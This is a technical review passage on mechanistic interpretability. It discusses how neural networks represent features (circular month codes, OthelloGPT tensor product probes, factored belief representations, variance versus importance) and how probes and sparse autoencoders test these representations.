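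The same thing happens on a larger scale if a few underlying patterns, such as topic or season, account for most of the co-occurrence between words. Training can then align the directions with those patterns, so that words that often appear together reinforce one another. This also takes smaller weights. The squared weights add up to about d if the model keeps d features apart and filters out their interference, but only to m if it projects them onto m shared patterns. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, therefore favours the shared arrangement.

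The network could hardly reconstruct the word "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In real text, the network recovered it fairly well, and in 81% of the test chunks containing "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction. Related words, such as the band members' surnames, pushed the output for "Beatles" up, while the negative constant and the ReLU usually kept it at zero when those words appeared without "Beatles". The network was largely inferring "Beatles" from the surrounding words, as in a correlational code, where overlap between directions lets other words serve as cues.

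Related words also formed clusters. In a network with 200 dimensions, verbs, names and sports terms each had their own region. The clusters faded as the network grew to 800 dimensions, but came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental interference, where unrelated features share dimensions because they are rarely active together, from structural interference, where features share dimensions because they are related. A researcher who removes all overlap to list features separately removes the noise but also loses the information about how features are related.

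The bag-of-words network differs greatly from a language model. It ignores word order, only has to copy its input, and uses the same weights to store and to read. The team found similar clusters and circles in a two-layer transformer, but that network's task was also to report which words it had seen.

### Why the months form a circle

In the bag-of-words network, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. January appears with December and February more often than with August, and Prieto and colleagues got the same circle when they plotted the two main patterns of variation in the month words directly from the raw data. "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months they tend to appear with. December therefore helps the network reconstruct "Christmas", but if a text lists all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancel and the network doesn't reconstruct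 "Christmas".

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved why this happens in models like word2vec, which learn their word vectors from co-occurrence counts. Suppose that how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them. The table of co-occurrences then has the same row over and over, shifted by one place each time. The main patterns in any such table are waves, which come in sine and cosine pairs. The slowest wave, with one cycle a year, is the strongest, so the two largest components of the vector for month t are proportional to:

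(cos(2πt/12), sin(2πt/12))

As t runs from 1 to 12, this traces a circle. Faster and weaker waves add ripples in other dimensions. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open, rippled curve.

The circle remained even when the researchers deleted all the co-occurrences between months from the table. The use of words like "ski" and "beach" also varies with the seasons, and a handful of such words is enough to recover the order of the months. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths from how musical chords occur together.

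Whether features form a circle also depends on the number of dimensions available. When Prieto and colleagues trained networks on twelve artificial features with month-like correlations, the features formed a circle in up to five dimensions. From six dimensions, they formed opposite pairs instead, and with twelve, each feature had its own dimension.

Each month in the bag-of-words network has its own direction, and a linear readout recovers the months almost perfectly. Prieto and colleagues conclude that a circle can be an arrangement of ordinary one-direction features, so a circle doesn't by itself refute the linear representation hypothesis. This complicates the argument in Lee and colleagues' survey, which treats the circle of weekdays as proof that not all features are directions.

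### Presence and value

Some circles do not come from co-occurrence. Networks trained to add numbers that wrap around at a limit, as hours do on a clock, often arrange the numbers in a circle. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add modulo 113 and found a circle even though they showed it each pair of numbers only once, so that no two numbers were correlated.

To explain this, they distinguish two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as a latitude or the sine of an angle, and a weighted sum of the activations gives its value. If presence-coding features form a shape, the shape comes from correlations in the data and a shortage of dimensions. Value-coding features form a shape because the network computes with the quantities, and would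 do so even if there were plenty of dimensions.

The team's second example was a network that learned which way one American city lies from another, for instance that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Linear probes trained on some of the cities explained 98% of the variance in the other cities' coordinates. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the coordinate directions, but to 22% when they removed only those directions.

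Coordinates like these are a third kind of structure. They are continuous, unlike symbols, and two directions carry most of the information instead of many weak cues. A symbol-like code could still use them as fillers, and a code made of many weak cues could include them as strong ones.

However, a smooth shape doesn't prove that a network uses a continuous quantity. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the circle of weekdays in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. In an early layer, they moved the activation for a weekday steadily around the circle. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days, as expected if the model uses seven separate values. When they intervened close to the output, the change was smoother, as an earlier study had found.

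Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the gaps between days represent anything. Time of day was one candidate, because earlier work had found that phrases like "early morning" shift a weekday slightly towards the day before. They saw the same shifts, but "very rainy" had about as much effect. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by about a minute at most, while an equally large push along a separate early–late direction changed it by one to two hours. The gaps didn't represent uncertainty either. Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the activations towards the centre of the circle rather than around it.

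The weekday circle therefore looks like a continuous quantity but works more like a list of seven items, at least in the early layers. This may be especially likely for weekdays, since no day comes between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues haven't yet run the same tests on a concept that varies continuously, such as colour.

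## Can the same activations fit both descriptions?

The number of features in a network can depend on how a researcher describes it. One example is OthelloGPT, the network whose activations record "my stone" and "your stone". It is an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal Othello moves from 20 million game transcripts, and each of its activation vectors has 512 numbers. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) read the board from those vectors in several ways.

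The linear probes treat every combination of square and state as a separate feature with its own direction. There are 64 squares, and each is mine, yours or empty, so there are 192 directions. The tensor product probe has one vector for each square, one for each state, and a binding map that turns the activations into a table of numbers. To score "C3 is mine", it multiplies the table by the vector for C3 on one side and the vector for "mine" on the other. Another version uses vectors for rows and columns instead of squares.

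| Description | What it lists | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Every combination of square and state | 192 |
| Tensor product probe | 64 squares and 3 states | 67, plus a binding map |
| Row-and-column version | 8 rows, 8 columns and 3 states | 19, plus a binding map |

All three read the board with about 99% accuracy. The first looks like a list of atomic features and the other two look like reusable parts, but they describe the same activations.

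### One probe inside the other

As a formula, the tensor product probe's score for square s and state c is:

score = rₛᵀ B f_c

Here rₛ is the square's vector, f_c is the state's vector, and B is the table that the binding map makes from the activations. Suppose there are only four activations and B is [[h₁, h₂], [h₃, h₄]]. If the vector for C3 is (1, 2) and the vector for "mine" is (1, −1), the score for "C3 is mine" is h₁ − h₂ + 2h₃ − 2h₄. A linear probe with the direction (1, −1, 2, −2) gives the same score.

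Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg calculated all 192 directions in this way and compared them with the linear probes, which they had trained separately. When the square vectors had 64 numbers each, the two sets matched almost perfectly. With 56 numbers, they were still very similar.

The close match at 64 is less impressive than it looks because, with 64 numbers, each square can have its own axis, and the binding map can then store each square's directions separately. The team acknowledges that the probe is just the linear probes in another form. The table's count of "67 vectors" leaves out the binding map, which holds nearly all of the probe's parameters.

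The team also edited the network's representation of the board. In 1,000 test positions, they changed the activations as if the stone on an occupied square had changed colour or disappeared. With the linear probes, they added the direction for the new state. With the tensor product probe, they replaced one square-state product with another and converted the difference back into activations. With both methods, the network's predicted moves almost always matched the legal moves on the edited board, even after several edits at once, though the team tuned the strength of the edits for each position. This is good evidence that the network uses the board information, but it doesn't favour either description.

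### How much shorter is the second description?

A vector of 52 numbers for each square is enough for 99% accuracy. The tensor product probe then has 56,582 adjustable numbers, compared with 192 × 512 = 98,304 for the linear probes, which looks like a 42% reduction.

Most of this saving comes from a redundant direction for each square, not from shared structure. Both probes use a softmax to turn a square's three scores into probabilities, and adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change those probabilities. Two directions per square are therefore enough, for example one that compares "mine" with "empty" and one that compares "yours" with "empty". That makes 128 directions, or 65,536 numbers, and reduces the saving to about 14%.

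The tensor product probe also has more parameters than it needs. Its state vectors are three points in a plane, and stretching and shifting the plane can move them to any other three points that aren't in a line. The binding map can compensate for the stretch, and the softmax ignores the shift, so the state vectors add no information. The probe is equivalent to two directions for each of 52 squares, plus the coefficients that combine these into directions for the other 12. That takes 53,872 numbers, about 18% fewer than 128 separate directions would take. The row-and-column version has 65,670 numbers, slightly more than the 128 directions it could replace.

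Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg checked whether any compression of the linear probes would do as well. They approximated the 192 directions using 80, which takes about as many numbers as the tensor product probe, and accuracy fell to 85%. They needed 120 to get back to 99%. But this comparison favours the tensor product probe, because they trained it to read boards and fitted the approximation only to match the original directions closely.

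The square vectors provide better evidence of structure. About 60% of a square vector's nearest neighbours belong to neighbouring squares on the board. The distances between squares, in rows and columns, explain 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are. When the team replaced OthelloGPT's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each square and state, these distances explained only 24%. So the network doesn't assign directions to squares at random. But this doesn't show that it has one reusable "mine", because neighbouring squares often change together in Othello, and the bag-of-words network also gave related features similar directions without using roles. The team doesn't claim that OthelloGPT computes tensor products or keeps squares and states in separate subspaces.

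### Four methods from one formula

Zhang and McCoy show that several common methods for studying networks would work if activations had role-filler structure. They fitted a linearly transformed tensor product to the activations of six language and embedding models on sentences like "the actor will see the chef", which used 77 occupations and five verbs. They then used the fitted formula to calculate what each method should produce.

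Subtracting the vector for "the doctor will help the student" from the vector for "the lawyer will help the student" cancels everything the sentences share and leaves (lawyer − doctor) ⊗ subject, transformed by W. Adding this difference to the vector for "the doctor will see the chef" should give the vector for "the lawyer will see the chef". In these analogies, the calculated differences worked at least as well as differences between real sentence vectors.

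**Linear probes.** To find the subject, one can approximately undo W, unbind the subject role and compare the result with the known fillers. These steps are all linear, so they combine into a single probe that needs no training of its own. For the model EmbeddingGemma, this probe identified the subject 100% of the time, compared with 99.8% for a trained probe. For ModernBERT, the figures were 90% and 99%.

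A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Zhang and McCoy built one with 159 features, one for each word in each role it could fill. On average, it explained 96% of the variance in the activations.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Using the formula to calculate the difference between the two runs had almost exactly the same effects as the usual method, with correlations above 0.999.

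A researcher who finds 159 separate features may therefore be looking at combinations of 82 words and three roles. Finding separate features with probes or sparse autoencoders is not evidence against role-filler structure.

It isn't strong evidence for it either. The filler vectors had 128 or 256 numbers for 82 words, and the role vectors had four numbers for three roles. W could therefore give every word-role pair an unrelated direction, just as the full-size Othello probe could give every square its own directions. The autoencoder also gives each feature a continuous strength, so it can capture variation that the formula misses. For the language model OLMo-2-13B, the formula explained 64% of the variance, but the autoencoder built from it explained 98%.

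### What could break the tie?

One possibility is to prefer the description that is shortest overall, counting both its rules and the corrections it needs. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, base a definition on this idea. They write K(Z) for the length of the shortest program that outputs a set of activations Z. They assume that this program describes each activation with a "sentence" of discrete symbols, turns the sentences into vectors by some rule, and then corrects the errors. Compositionality is:

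C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W)

In this formula, W stands for the sentences, not a matrix. K(Z|W) is the length of the program when the sentences are already known, so it covers only the rule and the corrections. The ratio is high if the activations can express many things through a short rule. A lookup table of noun pairs scores low because its rule has to list every pair, while a rule that reuses one vector per noun scores higher.

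This definition easily rules out a lookup table of whole boards. It is much less useful for separating atomic features from role-filler pairs, because 192 square-state features already describe a board in reusable pieces. In Othello, the tensor product probe uses 11,664 fewer numbers than the linear probes. At 8 bits each, that is about 93,000 bits, or 0.3 bits per board if we apply the probe to 300,000 boards. If correcting its errors took a third of a bit more per board than correcting the linear probes' errors, this advantage would disappear. Two probes with "99%" accuracy could easily differ by that much.

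The shortest program is also impossible to compute in general. Elmoznino and colleagues estimated a version of their measure for cases where the sentences are given in advance, such as captions in several human languages, but not for a trained network whose symbols are unknown.

Cruder versions of the idea are already in use. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) calculates that a sparse autoencoder can describe a GPT-2 activation in 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for listing its 768 numbers, though the autoencoder's reconstruction is only approximate. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares single directions with blocks of directions that switch on together, in models of images. If a dictionary has 4,000 directions and 32 are active, identifying the active ones takes about 265 bits. If the directions are grouped into 1,000 blocks of four and eight blocks are active, it takes about 64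 bits. In the paper's image models, the descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions. This is evidence for grouping, but a block isn't necessarily a role or a filler.

Combinations left out of training provide a stricter test. Suppose a researcher trains the probes only on boards where C3 is yours or empty. The linear probes can't learn the direction for "C3 is mine" from those boards. The tensor product probe can calculate it from the vector for C3, which it learned from the other two states, and the vector for "mine", which it learned from other squares. This only works if the square vectors are compressed, because with full-size vectors, half of C3's share of the binding map would still be arbitrary. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg don't report a test like this, but Zhang and McCoy left out some word-role pairs, and their formula predicted them well.

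Editing one part can also distinguish the two descriptions. A researcher could calculate the edit for "C3 is mine" without having fitted that combination, then check whether the network plays accordingly. Edits to combinations already in the fit are less informative, because an edit made with the tensor product probe also only adds a direction to the activations.

### Is there a complete list of features?

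These tests compare ways of listing what activations contain. In 2024, Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, questioned whether such a list could be complete. Smith was criticizing the "strong feature hypothesis", the view that a network computes entirely with directions in latent space and that each direction has one meaning a person can understand. If that were true, a long enough list of features would fully describe the model.

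Smith accepts that many features are directions, but gives several reasons to doubt the stronger view. One is that a dictionary of features can grow without explaining more about the network. Even if the network stores colours and shapes as reusable parts, a large dictionary could list every coloured shape separately, and one with enough entries could list every input.

Some variables also can be understood only through how the network uses them. A loop counter in a program has a clear function but corresponds to nothing in the input. If a network had a similar variable, looking at the texts that activate it might not reveal what it is for.

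Smith's most fundamental objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without storing it explicitly. If a chess program chooses one move over another because of a 200-move search, it may have no feature that represents why the move is better. Finding a stored rule doesn't complete the explanation either, because something still has to apply the rule, and if that always required another stored rule, the explanation would never end.

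*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) rejects the strong claim for transformer language models, citing Smith. Smith later wrote that the original argument should have been more confident. Smith now finds it more defensible to say that directions are the network's main internal format, whether or not people can understand each one, but is still sceptical of that claim.

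In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah defends the weaker claim that features behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Such features need not be one-dimensional, so a circular feature can still be linear. Olah thinks that any multidimensional feature can probably also be described as a collection of one-dimensional features. But a continuous circle contains infinitely many directions, and there may be no natural way to choose among them, so the number of features again depends on the description.

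Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the best reason to think that the choice of feature list may not be arbitrary. They assume that each activation is a sum of at most K features from a list of M, that the active features can be recovered from the sum, and that every combination of K features occurs at sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other list can describe the same activations with fewer features per input. Any shorter list needs at least 2K features for some inputs, and any list of M features that uses at most K per input must be identical to the original.

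If a single word, "sidewalktree", replaced "tree" and "sidewalk", it would save a word whenever both are present, but describing a tree on its own would require two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk".

The theory also predicts that larger sparse autoencoders will keep the common features of smaller ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn each text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 directions had close matches in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 directions. In the largest, they found both broad and narrow features, such as food, potatoes and hash browns. This is good evidence against the concern that larger dictionaries just split concepts into ever smaller pieces.

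The proof doesn't answer Smith's point about knowledge that isn't stored explicitly, because it assumes that activations are sums of features. It also doesn't apply when features are mutually exclusive, because some combinations then never occur. For example, the Othello square C3 can't be both "mine" and "yours". If OthelloGPT's activations were exact sums of square-state directions, adding a vector to all three C3 directions and subtracting it from all three D3 directions would leave every sum unchanged, because each square has exactly one state on every board. The new list of directions would be just as short and use just as many features per board.

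If only one dictionary fit the activations, we still wouldn't know whether its entries share parts. Peng and colleagues compare dictionaries whose entries are added together, but they don't test whether some entries can be calculated from others. For example, "cats as subject" could appear in every good dictionary even if the network builds its direction from reusable parts for "cats" and "subject".

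## What do dimension counts and geometry reveal?

A researcher can often list a network's features in several ways, but the number of dimensions that the activations fill doesn't depend on the list. Some codes need far more dimensions than others. Suppose a network processes pictures of a single object, which can have any of 10 colours and any of 10 shapes. If it adds a colour vector to a shape vector, the activations vary in at most 9 + 9 = 18 dimensions. If it has an unrelated vector for each of the 100 coloured shapes, the activations vary in 99 dimensions.

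### Two ways to count dimensions

Real activations vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so researchers need to discount the small variations. They usually start with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, written λ₁, λ₂, ….

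One measure of effective dimension is the number of directions it takes to explain a chosen share of the variance, often 95%. Another is the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Suppose the eigenvalues are 6, 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The first two directions explain 90% of the variance, and it takes three to reach 95%. The participation ratio is 10² / (36 + 9 + 0.25 + 0.25), or about 2.2. It would be 4 if all four eigenvalues were equal and 1 if only one were above zero.

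The two measures can disagree widely. Suppose a correlational code has 100 cues, each with its own dimension and a variance of 1, and every pair of cues has a correlation of 0.5. One eigenvalue is then 50.5 and the other 99 are 0.5 each. The participation ratio is only 3.9, but it takes 90 directions to explain 95% of the variance. Correlations in the data can produce a low participation ratio, as topics did in the bag-of-words network, so a low ratio is not evidence of a few reusable parts.

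### Five hidden processes

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, avoided this problem by using artificial data, for which they could calculate how many dimensions each code would need. They trained small transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes, each of which emits one symbol per step. Three processes have three possible symbols and two have four, so there are 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations. Each combination is a single token, so the transformer receives only something like "token 347", with no sign that the token has five parts.

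To predict the next token, the network has to estimate what state each process is in. A belief about a process with three hidden states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so only two are free to vary. (Two of the five processes have no finite list of states, but a belief about them also takes two numbers.) Five separate beliefs therefore need 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while a joint belief about all five has 3⁵ = 243 numbers, of which 242 can vary.

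If the processes are independent, the joint belief adds no information to the separate beliefs, because each joint probability is a product of the separate probabilities. For example, if one process has a 70% chance of being in state A and another has a 60% chance of being in state B, the chance of both is 42%. Shai and colleagues call a code factored if it keeps the separate beliefs in perpendicular subspaces.

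Explaining 95% of the variance in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. A factored code should take 10, and a joint code 135. Linear regression also recovered all five beliefs accurately. However, the main model's activations had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint code. Models with 480-dimensional activations provide better evidence, because they had plenty of room for the joint code and still factored.

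The factoring began as soon as the network turned tokens into vectors. These first vectors had about 12 substantial dimensions, the number needed to identify the five symbols separately (two for each three-symbol alphabet and three for each four-symbol one).

### Are the subspaces really separate?

Five planes can fill ten dimensions without being perpendicular, so the team also had to find each belief's subspace. In a procedure called vary-one, they made sets of sequences in which one process's symbols varied while those of the other four stayed fixed. For each fixed background, they subtracted the average activation, which removes the other four processes' contribution. They then pooled the results from many backgrounds and ran a principal component analysis.

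At the 95% threshold, the dimension counts for the five processes added up to 14, while the data for all five together had 12 dimensions. The totals would be equal if the subspaces had no directions in common, so the subspaces overlapped somewhat. But this is a weak test of whether subspaces are perpendicular, because two equally strong directions only 30 degrees apart still count as two dimensions at this threshold.

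The team's second measure is stricter. It pairs the closest directions in two subspaces A and B, then the next closest, and so on, and averages the squared cosines of the angles between them:

overlap(A, B) = (1/d) Σ cos² θᵢ

Here d is the dimension of the smaller subspace. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. Two planes that share one line but are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 1/2. During training, the overlap fell sharply for all ten pairs of processes, but only when the team computed it from the two main directions for each process. This fits the prediction of two dimensions per belief.

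Vary-one only works if an experimenter can hold everything else fixed. This is impossible when one process depends on another, so the team proposes finding the subspaces by regression instead. They also trained a transformer on a chain of processes in which each depended on the symbols of earlier ones. Its activations settled at the predicted 10 dimensions, because someone who has seen the tokens can still update their beliefs about each process separately.

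### What happens when factoring loses information

In another set of runs, the tokens passed through a noisy channel, which sometimes replaced a token with a random one. If the first process's symbol in a token looks very unlikely, the token is probably noise, in which case its other four symbols are uninformative too. The beliefs about the five processes are therefore linked, and a network that represents them separately makes worse predictions.

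The team tried noise levels from 0.1% to 50%. At every level, the activations collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They stayed near 10 when the noise was 5% or less, but later spread into more dimensions at higher noise levels. Even at 50%, the variance ended up closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards factoring, even when it makes their predictions worse. That seems right for these small models, though the 95% threshold may exaggerate how long the factoring lasts. If information about the links between processes accounts for little of the variance, a network could be using it long before the dimension count rises.

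Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, gave less clear results. In a simple recurrent network with 32 numbers per activation vector, 10 dimensions explained about 95% of the variance. With 64 numbers per vector, it took about 16 dimensions, still far below 135.

A factored code is not necessarily symbol-like. The beliefs in these experiments are continuous probabilities. Three of the five processes were identical, but a factored code does not require the network to represent the same belief in the same way for all three. The network also has nothing to bind, because each process always supplies the same part of the token, whereas "cats" can be the subject or the object of a sentence. A tensor product representation with perpendicular roles is factored, because each role has its own subspace, but it also uses the same filler vectors in every role.

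### Is there one code for red?

Two measures from neuroscience test whether a code is shared across conditions. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, used them on recordings from monkeys' brains. For a network that sees red and green circles and squares, they work like this:

- **The parallelism score** is the cosine of the angle between the step from red to green for circles and the same step for squares. With more conditions, it averages over the pairs of steps. If the conditions can be paired up in several ways, Bernardi and colleagues use the pairing with the highest score.
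- **Cross-condition generalisation performance** is the accuracy of a linear classifier that learns to tell red from green on circles and is tested on squares, averaged with the reverse.

Here are three possible codes:

| | Reusable code | Separate codes | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| Green circle | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Red square | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
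| Green square | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0.5) |
| Parallelism score for colour | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Cross-condition accuracy for colour | 100% | 50% | 100% |

In the reusable code, the step from red to green is (1, 0) for both shapes. With separate codes, a classifier trained on circles learns to subtract the first number from the second. This gives 0 for both squares, so the classifier can't tell the red square from the green one. But a linear probe trained on all four objects could read colour perfectly from any of the three codes.

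The mixed code is the reusable one plus a third number that marks red circles and green squares. This number tilts the two steps away from each other, but not enough to make the classifier fail. It also lets a linear classifier separate red circles and green squares from the other two objects, which is impossible with the reusable code. Bernardi and colleagues found that the monkeys' brain activity was closer to this kind of mixed code than to a perfectly factored one.

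The monkeys had to learn to respond to four pictures under rules that switched without warning between two contexts. Just after a picture appeared, a classifier could identify the context from activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy. But when the team tested classifiers on conditions left out of their training, accuracy was no better than chance.

Bernardi and colleagues saw a similar contrast in a small neural network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to split eight digits into two groups of four. Linear classifiers could read all 35 splits from the network's last hidden layer, but only classifiers for the two splits the network had learned to report generalised to digits left out of the classifiers' training.

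These measures can mislead when a code has roles. In a tensor product representation, the step from cats to dogs is (dogs − cats) ⊗ subject when the animal is the subject and (dogs − cats) ⊗ object when it is the object. The cosine between these steps equals the cosine between the role vectors, so it is 0 if the roles are perpendicular. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs as subjects would then fail on objects, even though the code has a single vector for cats. A fairer test is to train a classifier to identify the subject in sentences with some objects and test it on sentences with others, because in a tensor product representation the step from cats to dogs as subject is the same whatever the object is.

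### Tests on language and vision models

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave language models a text version of the monkeys' task. The models responded to nonsense words such as "baf" and "teq" by choosing left or right, then received feedback on how much money they had won. Occasionally, all the correct answers reversed without warning. A model that has learned that there are two contexts can switch all its answers after one mistake, whereas one that learns each word separately has to make a mistake on every word before it adapts.

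Zeng and Wang compared sessions in which Llama and Qwen models made this inference with sessions in which they didn't. When the models made it, a classifier for context generalised better to words it hadn't been trained on (85.0% against 75.4%), and the parallelism score for context was higher (0.495 against 0.407). The code for the words was almost perfectly consistent in both kinds of session. So the geometry of context correlates with success on the task, but the difference is modest, and the context code was fairly general even when the models failed.

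Zeng and Wang also trained the models to make the steps between conditions more parallel, without training them on the task sequences. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, which suggests that the geometry helps. But the training had to use labels for the hidden context, so it may also have taught the models about the contexts in other ways. The labels alone probably don't explain the whole gain, because the same training improved accuracy by about 21 percentage points when applied to the higher layers but only 5 when applied to the lower ones.

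A mathematical result gives a reason to expect parallel steps in vision models. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) considered linear classifiers that learn yes-or-no concepts from some combinations and must recognise them in all the others. They also required classifiers trained on different sets of combinations to give the same probabilities. They proved that, under these conditions and standard training, each image's vector must be a sum of one vector per concept, and the steps for different concepts must be perpendicular.

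Real models, including CLIP and DINO, only partly fit this description. A sum of one vector per concept explained about 40–60% of the variance, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Rescaling the activations first kept a few strong directions from dominating this score. Models with higher scores also did better on combinations that the classifiers hadn't seen.

Steps for the same concept had an average similarity of about 0.54, compared with about 0.1 for different concepts. An untrained network showed part of the same pattern, though its steps for different concepts were more similar, at 0.32. Scores like these are therefore hard to interpret without an untrained network for comparison.

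Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their lists of concepts leave out how attributes bind to objects. A model could therefore have perfect geometry by their standard and still confuse a cat on a person with a person on a cat.

### Variance is a poor guide to importance

Dimension counts give most weight to the directions with the most variance, but these may not be the most important directions for the network's computation. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two independent features of a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and both had the same role in the final layer, but the easy feature explained over half of the variance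 in that layer's input and the hard one only about 5%.

Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Features rarer in the data also took up less variance. Another part is that networks can compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions.

A 95% threshold could therefore leave out a feature that the network computes perfectly. Comparisons between networks can go wrong in the same way. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained only on hard features. Their activations looked more like those of networks trained on easier features than like those of other networks trained on the same hard features.

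The mismatch can be extreme in language models. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) found that two of the 768 directions in GPT-2's final layer held 90% of the variance, giving a participation ratio of 1.4. Removing the variation along those two directions did no harm. Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance, which held 99% of it, made the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) about nine times as high. The model needed about 640 directions to stay within 5% of its original perplexity. The other five models Quemy tested also needed 70–90% of their dimensions.

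Quemy also found that pushing GPT-2's activations along the eight directions with the most variance changed the output only about a fifth as much as pushing them in random directions. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in the language model Mistral, where the 128 directions with the most variance had only 4% overlap with the 128 most closely related to a later layer's output.

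The number of dimensions also depends on what one wants to predict. In a middle layer of GPT-2, six coordinates explained 72% of the variation in how uncertain the model was about the next word, while predicting the word itself took hundreds. We can't tell from either number whether GPT-2 has a symbol-like code, because a model of English must track far more than five processes, and nobody can yet calculate how many dimensions it would need with or without reusable parts.

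Part of the problem comes from massive activations, a few coordinates with huge and nearly constant values. They can also distort the results of sparse autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing activations and so prioritize high-variance directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 47 of the 50 most important features in a GPT-2 autoencoder did not reappear when the researchers retrained it from a different random start. When they removed the highest-variance direction from the autoencoders' input, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features reappeared, depending on the model.

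## What can linear probes and sparse autoencoders show?

Variance is a poor guide to which features matter, so most researchers look for features directly. They train a linear probe to read a feature they already have in mind, or a sparse autoencoder to find ones they haven't thought of. Both tools can succeed whether the code is symbol-like or correlational.

### What a successful probe leaves open

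A linear probe that identifies the object of a sentence with 95% accuracy may be reading a slot that the network has for the object. But because a probe is itself a weighted sum, it could also be adding up a thousand weak cues that the network never combines. Likewise, a probe could read colour from any of the three codes for red and green shapes in the last section. Only an intervention can show whether later layers use the information.

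A more basic worry is that the probe has simply memorised its training examples. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, called a control task. The experimenter gives every word a random label, which the word keeps wherever it appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the labels are arbitrary, the probe can only learn them word by word. The measure is:

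selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scores 97% on the real task and 70% on the control task, its selectivity is 27 points. A more powerful probe might score 97% and 94%. Its success on the real task is then weak evidence about the network, because it does almost as well on meaningless labels.

Description-length probing, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov introduced in 2020, also takes into account how quickly the probe learns. Imagine sending a list of labels to someone who already has the activations. You send the first t₁ labels at full cost. Both of you then train a probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total number of bits is:

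L = t₁ log₂ C − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | activations)

Here C is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first tᵢ labels gives to the correct labels in the next block. With 1,000 yes-or-no labels, suppose the first 100 take one bit each. If the probe then gives every correct label a probability of 0.95, the other 900 take 67 bits, for a total of 167. If the probability is only 0.6 for the next 400 labels and 0.95 for the last 500, the total is 432. The two probes end up equally accurate, but the second needs many more examples.

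Neither safeguard distinguishes the two codes. A probe usually needs more examples to weight a thousand weak cues than to find one strong direction, so a correlational code should tend to give a longer description. A symbol-like feature that accounts for very little variance should tend to do the same.

### Probes limited to k units

A more relevant test restricts how many units the probe may use. The units can be neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder. The experimenter chooses a set S of k units and trains a classifier on those alone:

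score = b + Σ wᵢ zᵢ, summing over the k units in S

Here zᵢ is the activation of unit i, and wᵢ and b are learned. The test measures how accuracy changes as k grows.

In a correlational code, accuracy should climb slowly as units are added. With the independent 52% cues from the earlier calculation, it takes 1,000 units to reach 90%, and if the cues share errors, accuracy levels off well below that. With a symbol-like code, accuracy should rise steeply to a high plateau. One unit is enough if it stands for "the object is dogs", or a few dozen if the filler is a vector of 50 numbers.

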